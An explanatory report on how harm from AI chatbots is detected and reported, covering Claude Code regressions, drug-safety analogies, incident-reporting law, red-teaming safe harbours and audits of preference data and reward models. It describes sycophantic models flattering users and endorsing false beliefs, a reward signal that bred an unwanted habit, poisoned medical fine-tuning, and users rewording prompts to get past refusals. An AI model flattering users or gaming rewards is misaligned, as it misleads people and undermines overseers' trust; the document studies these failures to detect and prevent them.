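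Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a fault made the software keep clearing it at every later turn. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

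Anthropic withdrew the instruction to keep answers short after only four days. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with it, but engineers were by then investigating the other complaints. They removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one test. Because they were already investigating, they could find this fault without separate complaints about it.

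Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, found the decline independently by auditing 6,852 Claude Code session files, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She measured what Claude did and found that it had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, though the symptoms match. Her method didn't depend on how many users complained, so it avoided the largest delay in the formula.

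In 2025 Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its live systems. But in 2026 early complaints again looked like normal variation, and its tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, not in the servers behind it. Neither account gives the number of complaints, so outsiders can't tell how much of each delay came from a weak signal rather than slow diagnosis.

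### How far this applies to harmful behaviour

These were quality faults that made Claude worse at its job, and many of the people affected were programmers who could see the problem and had good reason to report it. Harmful behaviour is diluted in the same way, since dangerous advice in 0.8% of a chatbot's conversations is just as hard to pick out of the total. Several changes can also overlap, and tests can miss the kind of conversation in which the harm occurs.

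The lengths of these delays probably don't carry over to other cases. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but the flattery was widespread and easy to mock. Where users are grateful for bad advice, complaints may never increase. Software can also hide failures from people who would object to them. InfoQ quotes a user who says that drops in quality are obvious in conversation but "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work.

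The formula also leaves out the time users take to notice the harm. If that takes two months, the example's 28 days become about 88. Drug safety shows how long this delay can be. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about six drugs, each with one serious side effect. A statistical signal appeared 2 to 10 months after release for the three drugs whose labels listed the side effect from the start, and after 18 to 44 months for the three whose labels did not.

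Late reports were a bigger obstacle than the statistics. Reports of unlisted side effects typically reached the FDA six to eleven months after the patient fell ill. The statistical methods compare how often reports about one drug mention a symptom with how often reports about other drugs do. They detected liver damage from the antibiotic telithromycin even though only 28 of about 3.5 million reports linked the two.

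Hashiguchi and colleagues recalculated the dates as if those late reports had all arrived within 15 days. The signal linking the diabetes drug exenatide to inflammation of the pancreas would then have appeared within five months of release, instead of the 33 to 44 months it actually took.

Reports came faster once people knew what to look for. For telithromycin, the typical gap between illness and report fell from 328 days to 16 after the FDA issued a warning. The study covered only six drugs, and the researchers chose side effects that had received heavy press coverage, so publicity may have sped up some of these reports.

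## What keeps reports of harm from reaching the developer?

The drug reports in the study by Hashiguchi and colleagues arrived late, but many reports of harm never arrive. A report here means a written account of a harmful event. An engineer can learn far more from one than from a thumbs-down, because it can describe what happened after the conversation ended. It is also easier to lose, since several people have to act before an engineer reads it.

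Suppose the man who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets has a small stroke four months later. The chatbot's developer will learn of it only if the man connects the stroke with the advice, thinks the advice was at fault, finds somewhere to report it and is willing to do so. Someone at the company must then recognise what the report is about.

### Before anyone writes anything

He may never make the connection. He could not feel his blood pressure rising, and the doctor who treats him will ask which medicines he takes, but probably not where he got the idea to stop taking them.

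A user who connects the harm to a chatbot's advice may still blame himself, because the chatbot only said his plan sounded reasonable and he made the decision. He may also feel that he was warned, since chatbots carry notices that their answers can be wrong. The evidence for self-blame is indirect. Some participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described a flattering AI as objective, and people who think they got neutral advice will probably look for the fault elsewhere. Users who regret following advice but never return to say so leave no record of blaming themselves or feeling warned.

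The person harmed may not be a user. When Claude agreed with users that their relatives were stalking them, those relatives had no account, transcript or feedback button, and may not have known that an AI was involved. EU law will partly address this for formal decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that AI is being used. That would help a rejected job applicant, but not a relative whom a chatbot has accused.

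### Finding a channel and risking an account

People often don't know where to report. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, this was the most common reason for never having given feedback to ChatGPT. Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (2020), Hailu and Mohammed reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a side effect. The man with the stroke has a harder task. Rating buttons appear beside individual answers, so he would have to find a conversation from four months ago.

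Reporting can also feel risky because the company will want to see the conversation. A user who had asked about illegal drugs, or reworded a question to get round a refusal, would be giving evidence of rule-breaking to the company that can close their account. The clearest sign that this matters comes from researchers who test AI systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper led by Shayne Longpre, treats account termination as a serious enough obstacle to their work to need its own protection. It is unknown how many ordinary users keep quiet for the same reason.

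Some users complain on social media. This worked in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made its chatbot flatter users, and its praise for silly ideas was easy to see and fun to share. A post about a harm such as a stroke is less likely to spread, and even if an engineer sees it, a screenshot rarely shows the whole conversation or which version of the model produced it. Engineers working on OpenAI's Codex could trace a report to the hardware involved only after the team changed its feedback command, and they could not have traced a public post that way.

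### When another company built the product

Many people use a model through another company's product. Suppose the man got his advice from a pharmacy chain's app, which runs on a large developer's model. He complains to the pharmacy, which apologises, adds a line to the app's instructions telling the model not to discuss stopping medicines, and closes the case without telling the developer. That fixes the pharmacy's app, but the model still gives the same advice in other apps.

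The developer also loses the chance to see a pattern. If 100 companies each received two such complaints a month, none of them would see anything unusual, while a developer who received all 200 would have good reason to investigate.

The EU's rules on high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, cover part of this gap. An organisation that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the organisation using the system. But the provider may have built the system on another company's model, and neither this rule nor the provider's own duty to report to the authorities requires it to tell the model's developer. The law firm act legal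 warns in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that information about an incident is easily lost before the provider hears of it.

### How triage loses a report

Reports that reach the developer join a queue, where staff or software sort them. Sorting is hard because only a small share of reports describe serious harm. Suppose a company receives 10,000 written reports a day, of which 20 describe serious harm. Its software flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so about 218 reports are flagged and 18 of them describe serious harm. If staff have time to read only 100 of the flagged reports, they will see about eight of the original 20.

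Real software may do worse. GPT-4o-mini missed almost two thirds of the feedback that human annotators found in a study by Liu and colleagues, although finding feedback within a chat is harder than sorting reports that people have deliberately sent. The man's report might also be filed under "inaccurate answer", with complaints about film dates and football scores. If he didn't attach the conversation, privacy limits like Anthropic's could keep engineers from looking it up.

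These losses multiply. The man has to notice the harm, not blame himself, know where to report it, be willing to do so, and write to a company instead of posting in public. Then the pharmacy has to pass the report on, software has to flag it, and somebody has to read it. If 70% of reports survived each of those eight steps, about 6% would reach an engineer. If no reports were lost at one of the steps, that would rise only to about 8%, so a better reporting form cannot do much alone. The 70% is an invented figure, chosen so that the total loss matches the one measured for medicines.

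### Side effects of medicines

Health professionals can report a suspected side effect to a national monitoring programme. To find out how many side effects go unreported, researchers monitor patients in a hospital or general practice, count the side effects they detect, and check how many were reported.

*Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* describes a review by Hazell and Shakir (2006) of 37 studies from 12 countries on how often drug reactions go unreported. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the 43 estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

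That range makes it hard to correct the official count. If a share u of cases goes unreported, then

cases per report = 1 / (1 − u)

which gives about 6 cases per report at 82%, 17 at 94% and 50 at 98%. A regulator with 100 reports could be looking at fewer than 600 cases or at 5,000.

Later research shows that reporting varies widely even when the harm is obvious. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. The national programme received reports of 4% of the 674 cases over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. The two studies measured different things, but a gap this wide suggests that reporting depends heavily on local routine. The same review says that under-reporting can be "as high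 as 94%", which misreads Hazell and Shakir, since half of their estimates were at least that high.

The 94% under-reporting rate for medicines can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. The studies of medicines mostly concern professionals who examined the patient and knew which drug was involved, whereas a chatbot user often has to work out the cause alone. That suggests AI companies hear about a smaller share of harm. On the other hand, a user can complain in a minute, which is less time than a doctor needs to fill in a side-effect form. Medicines stay the same for years, so late reports still describe the current product, whereas a developer may have replaced its model several times in the four months before the stroke.

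The largest difference between medicines and chatbots is that researchers could count drug reactions independently of the reports. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is the search through Claude conversations, which could look for harm only in what users typed. The studies of medicines therefore support the modest conclusion that serious harm can go mostly unreported even where a reporting system has existed for decades and trained people are supposed to use it.

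### Protecting people who look for flaws

Outside researchers can look for harmful behaviour without waiting for someone to be harmed. A researcher could ask a chatbot about stopping each of 50 common medicines and send the developer the bad answers. But this testing can break a company's terms of use, since it often means trying to get a model to do what it shouldn't.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for such work.

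In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider changing this the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A researcher who can't predict the company's decision has little protection, especially if the findings are embarrassing. The companies also have reason to worry, because someone extracting instructions for a weapon can look exactly like a researcher testing whether it is possible. An independent reviewer could settle disputed cases, but not quickly enough to replace automatic account bans.

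*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up paper also led by Longpre, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everybody it affects. The shared infrastructure addresses the pharmacy problem, because a report of a flaw in one app could then reach the model's developer and the other companies using the model.

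In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable models, promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data and not using their findings as threats. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers people who test for large-scale risks, not a user who comes across dangerous medical advice.

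### What the law requires

The table shows the main duties as they stand in late 2026.

| Rules | Who must report | What | Deadline | Can the public report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive cases | Anyone may complain that a company has broken the Act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | As above; the code also asks companies to tell users about reporting channels |
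| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, through a state portal |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) describes a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* text sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems and lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

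Those deadlines do not apply yet. An amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but did not explicitly postpone Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives that duty the same new dates. Once the duty applies, a company that makes both the model and the product will report to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities.

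The duty for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that follow the Code of Practice must also look for incidents in police and media reports and on social media, which could recover some complaints that people post publicly. The code asks them to tell users about direct reporting channels "if available", so a company without a channel doesn't clearly have to create one.

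California's law covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The incidents the law covers are rarer and more extreme than those covered in Europe. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists tampering, loss of control, deliberate evasion of safeguards and the realisation of a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

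Members of the public can submit reports to Cal OES, the California governor's emergency office, through a portal linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The form must include a question about why the incident qualifies as critical, which few users could answer. Under the statute, in the copy on Counsel Stack, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

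New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says the act will require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a 72-hour reporting limit when she signed the first version in December 2025.

Most of these rules probably wouldn't cover the man's stroke. A general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, and one stroke is far from a catastrophe as California defines it. The EU's duty for general-purpose models could cover it as serious harm to health. But under the code, the 15 days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the other deadlines in the table also start at or after discovery. The deadlines therefore speed up the last step in reporting but do little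 about the earlier ones. A company that looked less carefully would have less to report, although the code's duty to search for incidents should limit this.

Companies' own arrangements are hard to judge from outside. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents, though one may have existed. It also described an agreement among leading developers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but a chatbot's bad advice about tablets would not obviously fit any of these categories.

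### Cost, poor reports and privacy

Reporting costs money, and the penalties for failing to report can be severe. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the EU's draft reporting template extensive and notes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A large developer can afford a reporting team more easily than a start-up with one app built on someone else's model. The cost is a good reason to keep forms short and allow incomplete first reports, but a weaker reason to have no reporting channel, since a company that hears about a fault early has fewer harmed users to deal with.

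Heavy fines can also encourage companies to report everything, which would give regulators the same triage problem as developers. Users' reports are noisy too. Of the replies that BlenderBot users had marked as inappropriate, paid annotators judged 46% to be good. A high reporting threshold limits the number of reports, but it excludes mild harm to many people, which a flattering chatbot might cause.

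One way to manage this is to combine a duty to report serious incidents with a voluntary channel for everything else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses both, as well as reports of near misses, in which harm could have happened but didn't. If the man had checked with a pharmacist and kept taking his tablets, that would have been a near miss. The chatbot's advice would have been just as dangerous, and the developer could have learned of it from a report four months before the stroke.

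Privacy is the most difficult obstacle to reporting harm, because a useful report usually contains the conversation. That conversation may include the user's medical history, or details about partners or colleagues who never agreed to share them. If a user's wife reported the advice he received, the company could not open his conversation for her without his consent. Letting people choose which messages to send would reduce the problem, but they might leave out the part that explains the fault.

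California exempts reports from public records requests, which protects the people who write them but also the companies they describe. Officials may share reports with legislators and the governor, though companies' trade secrets may be removed first (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names. A user who reported dangerous advice might never find out whether many others had reported the same thing.

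## How can preference data and reward signals be audited?

Even if a company never hears about the man's stroke, it still has his thumbs-up and the conversation in which he thanked the chatbot. Staff can audit such records without waiting for a complaint, checking what a model learns from a set of ratings or a reward signal. The steps below follow the data from the person who rates an answer to the finished model. A fault missed at one step may show up at a later one, though by then the company may have to retrain the model to remove it.

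### Step 1: Trace where each record came from

A preference record has three parts, each with its own source. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write this as a product of probabilities:

P(record) = P(question) × P(two answers | question) × P(choice | question and answers)

For each preference record, an auditor needs to know who asked the question, which model version wrote each answer, what instructions it had, and who chose between the answers. With that history, staff can trace an odd pattern to one data supplier, one account or one old version of the model.

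People tend to forget to check how the answers shown to users differ. If both answers say that stopping his tablets sounds reasonable, a user's choice between them cannot teach the model to be cautious. Movva and colleagues call the differences between answers in a dataset its "measurable preferences". They compared two public datasets whose annotators had the same instructions, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss the subject at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers at a time with instructions to express diverse values, and these differed much more in content. A company can check how its answers differ before it pays for any ratings.

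Tracing doesn't catch a mistaken judgement from a legitimate source. The man's thumbs-up came from a real customer in a real conversation.

### Step 2: Compare the raters with the users

The auditor next compares the rated conversations with all conversations by subject, language and length. Large gaps show which users are underrepresented in the training data. When building the data for Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%, however popular the character was, and required at least 10% to be opening exchanges. They adjusted other shares to match real traffic or a chosen target.

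This step catches a dataset full of role-play that a company is about to use for a general assistant, but it misses differences that the company doesn't record. As the simulated ratings showed earlier, matching the topics removes only part of the bias if satisfied and dissatisfied users aren't equally likely to leave ratings.

### Step 3: Measure how far raters agree

Two people choosing at random between two answers will agree half the time, so auditors usually correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

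κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agree on 75% of pairs score (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Low agreement between annotators makes it hard to tell whether a reward model is good. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses, trained reward models on different versions of the labels, and tested them on two sets of pairs. In one set, each pair had the label of one randomly chosen annotator, while the other contained only pairs on which all three agreed.

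| Reward model | Accuracy on randomly picked labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Trained on unanimous labels | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| Trained on randomly picked labels | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when tested on the randomly picked labels, but there was a gain of about four points on the unanimous pairs. Noisy labels did little harm in training, probably because individual quirks cancel out over many examples, but they made a poor test. Nie and colleagues caution that they measured how engaging a response was, and that work requiring factual accuracy may need stricter agreement.

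Some disagreement between annotators is a matter of taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to bullet points, while a strong majority prefer bullet points.

High agreement is no proof of quality either, since most raters may like the same harmful answer.

### Step 4: Find what the choices reward

The central method of an audit relates features of an answer to its chance of being preferred. The auditor lists features such as "more truthful" or "agrees with the user", and a person or a language model marks which answer in each pair shows each feature more. A regression then estimates how much each feature counts:

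P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Here φ is +1 if answer A shows the feature more, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if there is no difference. The logistic function σ also turns reward scores into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. Each weight α measures the effect of one feature while the others stay the same. A weight of 0 leaves the odds even, and a weight of 0.24 gives the answer that shows the feature more a 56% chance of being preferred.

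Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this method on 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 marked each pair for 23 features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%. A short list of readable features therefore predicted choices nearly as well as a large model that nobody could interpret.

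No feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features across variations of the analysis, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The models in that study are long out of date, but the finding is about the people who rated the answers, and researchers still use the dataset.

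### How length can imitate a taste for agreement

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers agrees with the user. The agreeing answer won 600 times, so 60% of preferred answers agree with the user, compared with 40% of rejected ones. This could mean that people reward agreement, but the agreeing answer was also the longer one in 750 of the pairs, so they may be rewarding length instead. The invented counts below show two situations that would both produce the 60%.

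| | Pairs | Wins for the agreeing answer if only length matters | Wins if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer is longer | 750 | 525 (70%) | 480 (64%) |
| Agreeing answer is shorter | 250 | 75 (30%) | 120 (48%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |

If only length matters, people pick the longer answer 70% of the time whether or not it agrees with the user, and the regression gives length a weight of 0.85 and agreement a weight of 0. If both matter, the weights are 0.33 for length and 0.25 for agreement, and an agreeing answer would beat an equally long rival about 56% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 60% and 40% figures could not tell these two cases apart.

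Agreement can still be a concern if its weight turns out to be 0 because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices. In the first situation, a reward model that favoured agreement would still predict 60% of the choices correctly. Adjusting for length can also hide a real effect. If flattering answers are longer because they contain compliments, the regression will attribute some of the effect of flattery to length. The auditor should therefore report the figures with and without the adjustment.

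### Discovering features automatically

Sharma and colleagues could only find effects for the features they had thought to list. Newer tools propose the features themselves.

Movva and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about 4 features from a fixed list of 32. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of what separates the answers. Another model applies that description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results reliably match the feature. A regression then relates the features to people's choices, adjusting for length.

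The team ran this on seven public datasets. The table shows how much a feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the user's request | Chatbot Arena | −31 |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | hh-rlhf | −14 |
| Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | −14 |
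| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |

The most worrying result comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers and vote for the better one. The refusals that scored highest on this feature were correct refusals of toxic requests, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer, which often contained unsafe material. A company that trained on these votes would teach its model to comply with toxic requests.

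The sustainability result shows why auditors also have to read the examples. About 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers looked at the conversations, sustainability seemed irrelevant to what people had asked. But a reward model could still learn to penalise it in conversations where it is relevant.

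Together, the features captured on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so much of what drives people's choices remains unexplained.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) have a language model read individual comparisons and propose principles that could explain them, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then votes on comparisons according to each principle, and the researchers keep the principles whose votes best match people's choices. To check the final list, they give it to a model and see how well the model reproduces the original choices.

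One test of Inverse Constitutional AI reversed every preference in a dataset of human judgements. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices when asked to pick the better answer, and 66% when it followed principles that the method had extracted from only 65 comparisons. The method can therefore expose data that rewards the opposite of what most people want. It can't show that raters had those principles in mind, and several different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well. Movva and colleagues report that their tool found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, and that Inverse Constitutional AI missed the votes against refusals.

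*Feedback Forensics*, by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), gives each trait a single score:

strength = κ × share of pairs in which the trait separates the answers

In this formula, κ measures how well the trait agrees with people's choices. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Confident statements scored 0.10, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. In another dataset, experts rewarded length less (0.30 to 0.32) than non-experts (0.37), and GPT-4-Turbo rewarded it most (0.38). Replacing the human raters with that model would have slightly increased the bias toward length.

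### Rare harms and wrong answers

The strength score can hide rare but serious preferences. If a warm, dangerous reply appeared in 1% of pairs and won every time, its strength would be only 0.01. This partly explains why refusals score just −0.05 in *Feedback Forensics* but count 31 points against an answer in the analysis by Movva and colleagues, which measures the effect where the feature occurs. Inverse Constitutional AI can also miss rare preferences, because by default it discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. An auditor concerned about medical advice should run the analysis on the medical conversations alone.

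These tools are also much better at detecting style than error. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The other tools ask a language model to judge truthfulness, and the model may miss the same confidently stated mistake that the user missed. An analysis of the man's conversation might well label the reply "reassuring" and "direct", but it would take someone with medical knowledge to notice that it was wrong.

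Meta runs a simpler check as part of its normal training process. Nie and colleagues define artefact features, which are mostly things that software can count in a response, such as length, emojis or the phrase "I feel like". They compare how often each feature appears in the responses annotators chose and in those they rejected, then do the same for the responses that the reward model accepted or rejected as training examples. They also remove pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model can't rely on such shortcuts. The check takes little enough effort to repeat on every new batch of data, but it can't measure anything as subtle as unearned reassurance.

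### Step 5: Test the reward model

A reward model may learn something other than what its raters intended. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning a stand-in for what the developer wants. The auditor therefore gives the reward model pairs of answers whose quality is known and checks which one scores higher.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared its scores for a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's mistake and for truthful replies. The model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

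They also used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, as Anthropic's researchers later did with disempowering replies. Two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. But the same model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, so it could evidently recognise truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

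Such tests can also confirm that a repair has worked. Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original Chatbot Arena votes and others after reversing the votes in up to 1,000 comparisons where voters had most clearly rejected a refusal. On a set of safety questions where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably change. The repair replaces the voters' judgement with the auditor's, so it depends on how well the auditor reads those comparisons. A careless auditor could teach a model to refuse harmless requests by reversing the wrong votes.

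Some researchers try to make reward models interpretable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model built on features that GPT-4o can describe in words. For example, one feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respect. An auditor could see which features raised or lowered a score, though GPT-4o's descriptions of them may be incomplete.

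Every test of this kind covers only the cases the auditor prepares. Training can push a model towards answers unlike any of them, as happened with version 12 of Meta's chatbot.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

*Where the goblins came from*, published by OpenAI in April 2026, describes an audit of a reward signal. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and OpenAI traced this to a reward for a personality setting. That reward was not based on users' ratings, but the same method would work on one based on thumbs-up clicks.

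The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff did not find this especially alarming, and the habit grew.

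After GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin", and OpenAI looked at where they were occurring. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

To find out which reward was responsible, staff used the coding agent Codex to compare answers that the model had produced during training. For the same task, they looked at how each reward signal had scored answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half.

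Comparing answers to the same task was a good way to avoid the problem with length and agreement. If answers on some subjects tended both to mention goblins and to score highly, a comparison across all tasks would have been misleading. The comparison doesn't rule out every other difference between the answers, since a playful answer may mention goblins and also be funnier. But OpenAI needed to know whether the reward was encouraging the habit, and it could learn that without knowing why those answers scored higher.

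The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks that it then reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which made the habit stronger. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

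OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it also had the habit of using these words. Staff had to add an instruction for Codex telling the model to avoid them.

About four months passed between the first clear sighting of the fault and the removal of the Nerdy personality, even though a keyword search could find the fault. Unearned reassurance can't be found that way. An auditor would need a reliable way to recognise it before comparing scores, and would probably rely on a classifier that made mistakes. The GPT-5.5 episode also shows why audits should happen early, because by the time staff understand a fault, its effects may already be in the next model's training data.

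### Step 6: Check what the trained model learned

Testing only the reward model can miss unwanted behaviour, because training can produce it even when the reward is sound. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

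Meta therefore counts the same artefact features in the model's own responses after each stage of training to see which stage introduced a change. The model's emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Meta reduced it in later versions by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of data.

Counting works only if the unwanted behaviour appears in the answers that staff look at. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to detect contaminated training data from a model's internal calculations. The method needs a trusted original model and a version fine-tuned from it, meaning trained further on new examples. It runs in four stages:

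1. Feed both models the same 10 to 30 prompts, without asking them to write answers.
2. Subtract the original model's internal activity from that of the fine-tuned one.
3. Use a sparse autoencoder to remove the part of the difference that reflects writing style.
4. Measure the size of what remains, and compare it with the result for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

Parekh fine-tuned small models on ordinary medical examples mixed with harmful medical advice. With only 1% harmful examples, the score perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones in the main experiment. A method that looked for harm in the models' answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text caused no false alarms.

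The reported test used 30 prompts, too few to show that contamination at 1% is invisible in a model's answers. A model that gave dangerous advice in one answer out of 100 would pass a test of that size about 74% of the time, so a larger test might have found the problem. The models had at most about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Detection was weaker for one of the four models, scoring about 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when an attacker used a compact form of fine-tuning that changes the model less.

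This method needs a clean model for comparison, which is harder to find when auditing user feedback. An outside customer who fine-tunes a published model can compare the result with a trusted original. A company that has trained on its users' ratings for years may have no recent model free of their influence, and a routine update changes so much at once that a large internal difference between versions would be normal. The method is better suited to catching tampering by a data supplier than to finding a bias that most users share.

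### Who can carry out an audit

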